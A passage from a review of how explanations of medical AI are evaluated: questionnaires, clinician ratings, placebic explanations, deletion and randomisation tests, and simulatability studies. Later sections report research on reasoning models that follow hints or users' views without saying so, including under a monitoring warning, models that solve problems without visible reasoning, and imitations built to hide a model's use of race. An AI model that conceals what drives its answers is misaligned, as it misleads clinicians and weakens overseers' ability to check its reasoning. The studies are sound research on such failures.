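Alabi and colleagues, who had built the tongue cancer tool themselves, invited 16 people who had recently published on machine learning in head and neck cancer to rate it. The 11 who answered were five cancer researchers, three machine learning researchers, a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon. Alabi and colleagues reported an average score of 0.74 (the published ratings add up to 404 out of 550, or just under 0.735) and concluded that the tool explains its predictions to a significant degree.

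The individual ratings are less favourable. Only five of the 11 agreed that the tool helped them understand what causes the cancer to return, while four were neutral and two disagreed. Alabi and colleagues had also reworded statement 3 to refer to changing the patient's values in the tool. Entering a different tumour depth is useful, but it isn't the same as asking for a more detailed explanation.

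There is little published evidence on whether the scale is reliable. The main study is *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations* (Rinderknecht, von Winning and colleagues, 2024). Experienced urologists at two German hospitals wrote 40 realistic but fictitious cancer cases. For each case, they obtained one treatment recommendation from ChatGPT-4 and one from a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment. Two cancer urologists at each hospital rated the recommendations for 20 cases, in a format designed to hide the source of each recommendation. They used the SCS first and a modified version two weeks later.

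The raters mostly agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. On the original scale, it was 0.90 for the tumour board's recommendations and 0.74 for ChatGPT-4's. However, Rinderknecht and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point of each other, so "neutral" matched "agree". They also report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.9 for both versions. This statistic measures how closely the answers to different statements rise and fall together, so it would be high if each rater formed one overall opinion and repeated it ten times.

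The study did not include a factor analysis, which would test whether the ten statements measure one thing or several. Holzinger and colleagues cite an analysis that found the System Usability Scale measures two things, how usable a product is (eight statements) and how easy it is to learn (two statements). The SCS covers even more topics, and if its statements measure separate things, one total score is the wrong summary.

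Rinderknecht and colleagues changed nine of the ten statements to suit cancer treatment, and the modified version is hardly a questionnaire about explanations. The statement about changing the level of detail became one about whether the recommendation listed all reasonable alternatives. The statement about using the explanations with one's own knowledge became one about whether the recommendation followed current guidelines. These new statements are good, but they concern the quality of the advice.

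Even so, ratings on the two versions agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. The urologists may have been expressing a general opinion of each recommendation, whatever the statements were about. There was also little room for disagreement, because the tumour board's recommendations averaged 0.992 on the modified scale, compared with 0.897 for ChatGPT-4's.

Rinderknecht and colleagues plan to use the modified scale in a trial with 110 cases. They will consider a language model no worse than the tumour board if its average score is at most 0.15 lower. If a model got the lowest rating for following guidelines and the highest rating for everything else in every case, it would score 0.92 and pass even against a tumour board with a perfect score.

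*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) presents a questionnaire about how predictable an AI system seems to its users. One item states that the user has seen enough responses to predict the system's behaviour. The developers collected ratings from 200 people who had worked with a fictional system and compared one-factor and three-factor models of the answers. The evidence favoured the one-factor model. The SCS still lacks a published test of this kind. The newer questionnaire also measures perception, but researchers can check that perception by asking users to predict what the system will do.

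### Asking clinicians to compare explanations

*Measures for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) presents another well-known questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate, among other things, whether an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete. The paper recommends separate measures for users' mental models of the system and for how well people perform with it, so the satisfaction score is not meant to replace either.

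Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, took two statements from this scale. One is that the explanation is intuitively understandable, and the other is that it helps the clinician make a proper decision about the case, which they call actionability. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine, each rated ten real COVID-19 patients from a set of 50. For each patient, software predicted whether they needed to be in hospital or could go home. The clinicians saw three explanations:

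- a feature attribution made with SHAP, a widely used method that shares out the prediction among the inputs
- a small decision tree that imitated the model near that patient
- a Bayesian network, which is a readable model that made its own prediction

SHAP got the best ratings overall, and the Bayesian network got the worst, but preferences varied by department. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. The emergency doctors preferred it in only 44%, and preferred the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud while answering, liked that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. Two clinicians rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about any of the three methods, so an average rating from a few clinicians is a weak predictor of what another clinician will think.

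Clinicians who found an explanation understandable also tended to say that it helped them make a proper decision. The study provides a check on the second claim, because Bergomi and colleagues deliberately chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones in every 100 judgements.

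The explanations may not be the only cause of this. No group judged the cases without explanations, and each clinician saw the five correct predictions first, which may have raised their confidence. The thinking-aloud sessions suggested that the wrong predictions were mostly for borderline patients. Still, the study shows that clinicians can rate explanations as helpful for decisions while accepting most of the software's mistakes.

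Brown, Oguss and colleagues reported a larger comparison in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026). They showed 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, the participants saw, in random order, a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the risk is high". They rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five findings they thought mattered most, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

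| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average number of changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure. As far as ratings go, this supports Brankovic and colleagues, who favour attributions for intensive care, over Dhar and colleagues, who recommend counterfactuals for clinicians. But the advantage was small, about 0.2 points on a scale four points wide after statistical adjustment. When the participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

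The ranking changes are the most interesting part of the study because they record something the clinicians did, but they have two weaknesses as evidence for attributions. The attribution displays showed 5.6 findings on average, compared with 3.8 for the counterfactuals, so clinicians had more to react to. A changed ranking also isn't necessarily a better one. If a nurse moves heart rate above blood oxygen after seeing a display, that could be an improvement or a mistake, and the study design gives no way to find out which. Brown and colleagues warn that self-reports may not match objective measures.

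### A computed score and three physicians

Recruiting clinicians is slow and expensive, so some researchers would rather have software grade the explanations. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested one such score in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*. They had proposed that a hospital might let an AI system act on lower confidence if it explained itself well, so they needed a way to score explanation quality. Their software gives a higher score to text that repeats the patient's data, contains causal words and medical terms, has a suitable length and expresses uncertainty. A sixth component was meant to reflect faithfulness to the model, but it was always 0 because the software had no access to the model.

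Three physicians rated the clinical usefulness of explanations for 50 intensive care cases on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings and the computed score was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.14), so for these explanations the score had at best a weak positive relation to what the physicians found useful. The ten cases the researchers had selected as "poor" received the highest computed scores (0.443 on average) and the lowest possible usefulness rating, 1.00. The ten selected as "excellent" received a lower computed score (0.314) and a usefulness rating of 3.30. An explanation earned credit for repeating a patient's measurements even if it misinterpreted them.

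The study can't quite show that the physicians were right and the formula was wrong, because the explanations contained serious errors. In almost every case they listed sodium as raising the risk, whatever its value, and one template printed Fahrenheit temperatures with a Celsius label and described normal temperatures as fever. The physicians also knew how each patient had fared and whether the model had been correct, which could easily have influenced their ratings. Yu and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of a bad metric from that of bad explanations. They recommend against using the current score to decide when an AI system may act alone.

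The physicians' own ratings have limits too. The physicians agreed fairly well when rating how accurately each explanation reflected the model, but they had no access to the model either, so they were presumably agreeing about plausibility. They also flagged a possible safety concern in about half of their evaluations, yet rated these cases almost as useful as the others (2.01 against 2.15). A hospital that collected only usefulness ratings would have learned little about safety.

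### Empty explanations and easier tasks

A more direct way to test ratings is to give people an explanation that contains no information, which psychologists call a placebic explanation. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, even though it told people nothing they didn't already know.

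In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a prototype food recommendation app. In their small study, placebic explanations raised people's trust and sense of understanding about as much as real ones did. If that holds generally, a study that compares ratings with and without an explanation could show a benefit even when the explanation is worthless.

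Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, followed this up with a task that people could do well or badly. Online workers practised chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also got placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group got explanations they could learn from, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

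The ratings did not distinguish the groups. Satisfaction with the assistant was about the same, and people did not rate the informative explanations as having more explanatory power than the empty ones. But the puzzles did distinguish them. The score for a puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

and it averaged 0.129 in the group with informative explanations and 0.102 in the placebic group, a statistically significant difference. For a puzzle solved in two moves, that is the difference between taking 30 seconds and taking 48.

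Shymanski and colleagues expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanations, but the empty ones didn't, so the experiment does not reproduce the boost that Eiband and colleagues reported. The informative group did not score significantly higher on the test than the group with no explanations, which scored 0.110. About 30 people per group answered the survey, too few to rule out modest differences in satisfaction. The researchers also discarded nearly half of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes. The experiment does support a narrow but important finding that, among people who got some explanation, ratings did not distinguish the kind that taught them something.

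Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had already questioned ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, which reports two online experiments and a study in which people thought aloud. They compared a simplified task, in which participants used an explanation to predict the AI's decision, with a real one, in which participants made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results on the simplified task did not predict results on the real one. Within the real task, how much people trusted or preferred a system did not predict how well they performed with it.

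The pneumonia alarm from the first section shows why. A doctor can predict the alarm just by adding up the program's points for age, oxygen and white cells, but deciding about the patient requires noticing when the points are misleading, for instance because the patient has heart failure. An explanation that makes the points easier to add up might not help the doctor notice when they mislead. This is a problem for Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded evaluation, which relies on simplified tasks. Such a test may still be worth running, but someone has to show that its results hold for real tasks.

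Neither the chess experiment nor the 2020 study tested doctors at work, and experts might be better than online workers at recognising an explanation that helps them. But the Pavia results give little reason to think so, because compliance with the software tended to rise with years of experience.

### What ratings are good for

Users are the best authority on some questions, such as what they want an explanation to show, and questionnaires are a sensible way to ask them. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 clinicians wanted an attribution to show only the few most important findings, and 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together. Preferences also affect whether people use a display. A busy nurse who finds it tiresome may stop opening it, even if it would have helped.

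Ratings also help find faults. Five of the 11 people who tried the tongue cancer tool were neutral about whether they felt confident using it, and Alabi and colleagues responded by suggesting notes on the meaning of the inputs and the tool's limitations. Physicians in the intensive care study gave the explanations a mean usefulness of 2.07 out of 5. A score that low is a good reason for developers to recheck the explanations, which in this case did contain errors. Publishing the answers to each statement is better for finding faults than publishing a total, because a low rating for "I needed no help" calls for a different fix than a low rating for "no inconsistencies".

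Researchers who want to measure understanding can pair each rating with a question that has a right answer. For example, they could ask doctors who have just rated the explanation of a pneumonia alarm whether the alarm would still have sounded if the patient's white cells had been normal (it would). They could also ask whether giving the patient oxygen until the alarm stops would treat the pneumonia. A doctor who strongly agrees that the explanation was clear but gets both questions wrong has a false sense of understanding, which the SCS would have recorded as a success.

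## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful, and whether readers can tell

Questionnaires cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because readers cannot check it against a model they do not understand. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat people's approval of an explanation as evidence only that it is plausible.

They also reject comparing explanations with an answer key written by people, although this check looks more objective. For example, a radiologist might outline the diseased part of an X-ray so that developers can measure how much of the heat map falls inside the outline. But the outline shows where a good radiologist would look. If the program used something else in the image, a faithful heat map would fall outside the outline and get a low score.

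For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Of these, 44% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and 24% had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not evaluated whether they were.

### Two programs with the same score

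The pneumonia program from the first section gives a patient 0.75 because of age, low oxygen and raised white cells. Suppose a second program gives the same patient 0.75 by starting at 0.10, adding 0.60 because the X-ray came from a portable scanner, and adding 0.05 for low oxygen. A program could easily learn to do this from hospital records, because staff take portable scanners to patients too ill to leave their beds. Such patients may have pneumonia more often, but the choice of scanner is no evidence about what is in this patient's lungs.

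Both programs now print "alarm because of low oxygen". The doctor sees the same patient, score and explanation each time, so the two explanations are equally plausible. A deletion test can distinguish them by replacing one input with an ordinary value, running the program again and measuring how far the score falls.

| Change to the patient's record | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
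| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Normal oxygen | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Age under 70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Normal white cells | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary scanner | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The alarm sounds at 0.50. Normal oxygen would have stopped it in the first program but not in the second, where only the scanner determines whether it sounds. "Low oxygen" is therefore a poor explanation of the second program's alarm, even though oxygen contributed a little.

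Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that other researchers have built on this idea. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the tester removes the inputs the explanation cites. Sufficiency is how close the output stays to the original when the tester keeps only those inputs. For the second program, removing low oxygen lowers the score by only 0.05, and keeping oxygen alone gives 0.15, which is 0.60 short of the original. An explanation that cites the scanner does much better on both measures, because removing the scanner lowers the score by 0.60 and keeping it alone gives 0.70.

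The same measures show why faithfulness is a matter of degree. In the first program, removing low oxygen lowers the score by 0.30, and keeping only low oxygen gives a score of 0.40. The explanation "low oxygen" is true and names the biggest factor, but it leaves out more than half of what raised the score.

### How deletion tests go wrong

A program usually needs a value for every input, so the tester has to replace any value they delete. Suppose the testing software replaces the oxygen level with a zero. Both pneumonia programs would then treat 0% as very low oxygen, and both scores would stay at 0.75. The tester would conclude that oxygen made no difference to the first program, when it was the biggest factor.

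The same problem is less obvious with images. If the tester covers part of an X-ray with a black square, the network receives a picture unlike anything in its training data. If the output then changes, the covered part may have mattered, or the black square itself may have caused the change. Filling the gap with realistic lung tissue helps, but then the result depends on what the tester considers realistic.

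Deletion tests can also miss inputs that duplicate one another. Suppose the second program adds its 0.60 if the record shows either a portable scanner or an order for a bedside X-ray. Removing only one leaves the score at 0.75, so each looks irrelevant. Removing both lowers it to 0.15, but with many inputs, nobody can test every combination. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of heat maps assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse.

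Another group of tests makes a small change to the input that should not matter. If a slightly brighter X-ray gets the same output but a very different heat map, at least one of the maps is suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are better at disproving faithfulness than proving it, because a proof would have to cover a very large number of inputs. A method that always coloured the middle of the picture would pass easily, whatever part of the picture the model used.

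Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in 2018 that would catch that heat map. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, which destroyed what the network had learned, and then drew the heat maps again. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they could not have been describing the network's learned behaviour. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those from properly trained networks.

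Randomisation tests are good at exposing a method that ignores the model, but passing one is weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct. Software that always cites the input with the second-largest weight would pass, for example. For the second pneumonia program, it would cite oxygen, and if the tester swapped the two weights, it would cite the scanner. The explanation changes with the model, as the test requires, but it is wrong both times because the other input has the larger weight.

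These tests are all proxies, because researchers have no authoritative record of the model's reasons to compare with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the proxies rely on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A claim that an explanation is faithful should therefore name the test used. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Only 11% included a user study, so most could not have found out whether a faithful explanation helped anyone.

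### An accurate imitation that hid race

Developers who explain a model with a simpler imitation often report the imitation's fidelity, the share of cases in which the two give the same output. Rudin objected that an imitation can match the outputs while using different inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether people with relevant training would notice this.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 American defendants on bail and asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students rejected race and gender above all, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and left out the two facts most students wanted. One of its rules classified African American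 men who did not pay rent as risky.

They also built three high-fidelity imitations of the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
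| Imitation with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with the wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. The students were told that the explanations showed only correlations. Judging by their written reasons, they mostly looked for race and gender, found neither in two of the imitations, and concluded that the model was acceptable.

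The trick works because other facts in a person's record can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the imitation can even agree with the model in every case, for example when the model uses one input and the imitation uses another that always has the same value. A deletion test on the original model could have exposed the problem, because changing a defendant's recorded race can change the model's output but not that of an imitation that doesn't use race.

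Six other students could explore the model through several explanations, and only one of them trusted it. The result is promising, but the group was tiny, and the result may depend on users knowing what to look for, as law students know to ask about race. A doctor might never think to ask about the scanner.

### Whether a chain of thought mentions what changed the answer

A language model can write out its own reasoning, called a chain of thought, which seems better than an imitation of that reasoning. Researchers usually test whether the chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

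As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

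Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 exam questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They changed the model's answer 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

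These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining cases to three other language models. This procedure gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

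| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's row, for example, a chain of thought can mention the professor, appear to work through the problem independently and arrive at the professor's answer. The word search counts this as disclosure, but a reader might well believe that the working determined the answer. The newer figures also should not be read as progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were blunter and the judge may have been more lenient.

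What readers learn also depends on which text they see. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. A doctor who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

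Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied hints more like the ones a working assistant would encounter. They asked 15 models about contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them information about the user's views. The model received this information either in the user's message or from a software tool, as if it had looked up the user's emails. The information was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the view. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the information.

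They did not count a bare mention of the user's views. The chain of thought had to record a decision to tailor the answer to them. The share of all answers that follow the user's view without such a record is

unrecorded share = share that follow the view × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the user's view and 60% of those record the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the user's view without recording the decision.

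All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the view, and also when it came through a tool. The gap between views in the user's message and views from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. This is a bad sign for medical assistants that search patient records. If a doctor wrote "probably pneumonia" in an earlier note and the assistant agrees, it may list the symptoms in its reasoning without recording that it followed the note. But Gema and colleagues tested opinions, so the percentages may not hold for diagnoses.

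### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network's computation runs through many parts at once, and a written explanation has to compress it. The explanation can leave out the hint without the rest being false.

Zaman and Srivastava ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. They then applied other tests to the failed chains. One replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed chains passed this test, and the figure reached 60% for one model with one kind of hint. Another test altered the model to "unlearn" a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at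 least half of the chains they could evaluate contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question and estimated how often a set of them would include at least one that mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% with sets of 16. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual markings, larger sets made little difference. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure rises quickly with set size even when few chains mention the hint. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning it, a set of 16 will include at least one mention 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A doctor normally reads only one chain, which would not mention the hint nine times out of ten.

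The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. An engineer may want to know whether the written steps contributed to the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava give good evidence that they often do. A hint can affect the answer through these steps, by leading the model to write an argument for the hinted answer. But a doctor who reads that argument will think the diagnosis came from the symptoms, when it came from an old note in the record. Even if we call the explanation incomplete, it still misleads the doctor by leaving out the fact that matters most to them.

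Sometimes there is no written reasoning to check. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that take strong contest students about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

### How people read reasoning text

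Even if the written steps contribute to the answer, a reader may misunderstand how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with school-level maths problems that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had solved. They removed one sentence from the reasoning and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the removed sentence had influenced the original version.

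Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. For each question, they saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and picked which of the four had influenced the target. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised the score only to 40%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and neither did people who knew about reasoning text.

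In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model went on to write about something else. The earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints is an obvious candidate, but it is not the correct answer.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. The length of the sprints was in the question, so the model still had it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. The remark about breaking the problem down affected what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its answer. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot trace how one sentence leads to another in these texts, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts an answer depends on, which is what a doctor would usually want to know.

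The texts that help models most are also not the ones people find clearest. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of training text: DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, summaries of that reasoning, explanations written after the fact, and short derivations that a conventional program assembled from the relevant facts. For three of the four models, training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy.

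A hundred people then rated the texts, with 25 people rating each kind. The program's derivations got the highest average rating, about 4.8 out of 5, and R1's reasoning got the lowest, about 3.4. Readers also found R1's reasoning by far the most demanding. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce separate explanations for users and not expect one text to serve both purposes.

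That advice is reasonable, but the paper's own results show its danger. The derivations scored 4.86 for helping readers understand why the model had reached its conclusion, although no language model had produced them through its own reasoning. The rating labelled "faithfulness" measures plausibility, because it records whether readers saw gaps in the reasoning or conflicts with the given facts. A summary for users may be easier to follow because it leaves out the part that would have made them doubt the answer.

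*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* treats plausibility as something that whoever provides an explanation has an incentive to pursue. A company that sells diagnostic software benefits when doctors find its explanations convincing. If it chooses explanation methods by asking doctors which they like, it will tend to choose persuasive ones, even if nobody at the company intends to mislead them.

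### Why a complete account doesn't solve the problem

A complete and faithful account of a neural network is the list of its weights and the arithmetic that combines them. The company could show all of this to avoid choosing what to leave out, but a person who read it would still not know why the alarm went off. Reading ten million weights at one per second, day and night, would take 116 days.

Any explanation that a person can use must therefore leave things out. According to KInIT's *Are the explanations we consider to be good really good?*, developers who choose explanations by a computed score that favours fidelity over understandability may get explanations so complex that they do more harm than good.

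A third invented pneumonia program shows how a simplified explanation can mislead. It starts at 0.10, adds 0.25 for low oxygen, and adds 0.02 for each of 20 minor findings, so a patient with all of them again scores 0.75. The complete explanation has 21 items. Most of the clinicians Brown and colleagues surveyed wanted to see only the few most important findings, so the designer shows one line, "low oxygen: 0.25". The line is true, but a doctor could easily infer that the alarm would not have sounded if the patient's oxygen had been normal. It would still have sounded, because the score would have been 0.50.

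Some of that loss is avoidable. The display could read "low oxygen: 0.25; 20 smaller findings: 0.40 together". This is still short, and the doctor can see that oxygen made up less than half of the total. They can't see whether one of the 20 is something they would object to, such as the type of scanner. An auditor with more time could open the full list. The right amount of detail, and how much faithfulness a designer can acceptably give up, depend on the reader's task.

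Rudin's reply, published in its final form in 2019, is that developers should stop building models that need simplifying. If a model consists of a few rules or a short sum, the doctor can read the model itself. The explanation is then complete because it is the model that produced the output. The bail experiment supports this, perhaps better than its designers intended. Their "black box" was a readable set of rules, and nine out of ten students who saw those rules refused to trust it. The students misjudged the model when they saw an imitation of the rules instead.

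Readers still have to interpret a readable model. The second pneumonia program is very simple, but a doctor who sees "portable scanner: 0.60" has to realise that the scanner is not a symptom. A readable model can also be too large to take in quickly. An expert can study the 46 curves of the 2015 pneumonia model one at a time, but a doctor with a patient waiting will probably want a summary, which leaves things out.

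The bigger limit is that nobody knows how to build readable versions of language models and other large general-purpose models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer readable models where they are feasible, but they acknowledge that for these large models, explanations added afterwards are often the only tools available. A hospital can already follow Rudin's advice and use a readable model to calculate a risk score from a few dozen measurements. If it wants a language model to read patients' notes, it has to rely on an explanation that may be unfaithful, and its doctors cannot tell whether it is by reading it.

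## Experiments on predicting a model and finding its faults

Even when readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can test what those readers learn from it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between how a person expects a system to behave and how it actually behaves. The most direct way to check for that match is to ask the person to predict what the system will do, then run it. This test does not rely on the person's own judgment of how clear the explanation was.

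### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on a new or altered input. People can usually predict some outputs without any explanation, so researchers measure accuracy twice and subtract:

gain in simulatability = accuracy after seeing explanations − accuracy before

If a group of nurses predicts 60 of 100 outputs correctly before seeing explanations and 68 of 100 afterwards, the gain is 8 percentage points.

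The test has two common forms. In a forward test, the person predicts the model's output for a new case. In a counterfactual test, the person sees a case and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that case.

Accuracy can also rise without any gain in understanding, most obviously when the explanation gives the answer away. If the pneumonia program prints "score 0.75" beside a patient, anyone who knows the threshold can predict the alarm for that patient. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that participants in three earlier studies were tested on the same cases they had seen explained. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others.

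People can also score well by ignoring the model. If a model is right about 90% of patients, a doctor who diagnoses every patient correctly will predict 90% of its outputs without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs in their forward test, which would lower that doctor's score to 50%. Finally, people may improve just by seeing more of a model's outputs, so researchers have to take the "before" measurement after people have studied the same examples without explanations.

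### Five kinds of explanation, two clear gains

Hase and Bansal ran both forms of the test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases, predicted the network's outputs for new cases, studied the original 16 again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for the new cases again.

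Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation. LIME, a feature attribution method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case. Anchor gives a rule, and cases that satisfy it usually get the same output. The prototype method shows a similar example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the output. The composite method combines all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test.

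| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on census records and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Even these may be due to chance, which alone would produce about one significant result among 20 estimates. But most of the estimates have a margin of error of 8 to 12 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

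The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings were a poor guide to whether the explanation had helped. For film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For census records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, though a weak link is still possible. The composite got some of the highest ratings for both types of data without clearly improving predictions for either.

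In one of the failures, a student could read the explanation from either Anchor or LIME correctly and still not know what would change the output. The network rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted the switch. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive output, which did not cover what would happen without that word. LIME had given tiny weights to all three changed words.

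*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a 2018 study in which visual explanations did not help people predict the behavior of a model that answered questions about pictures.

### When a language model explains itself

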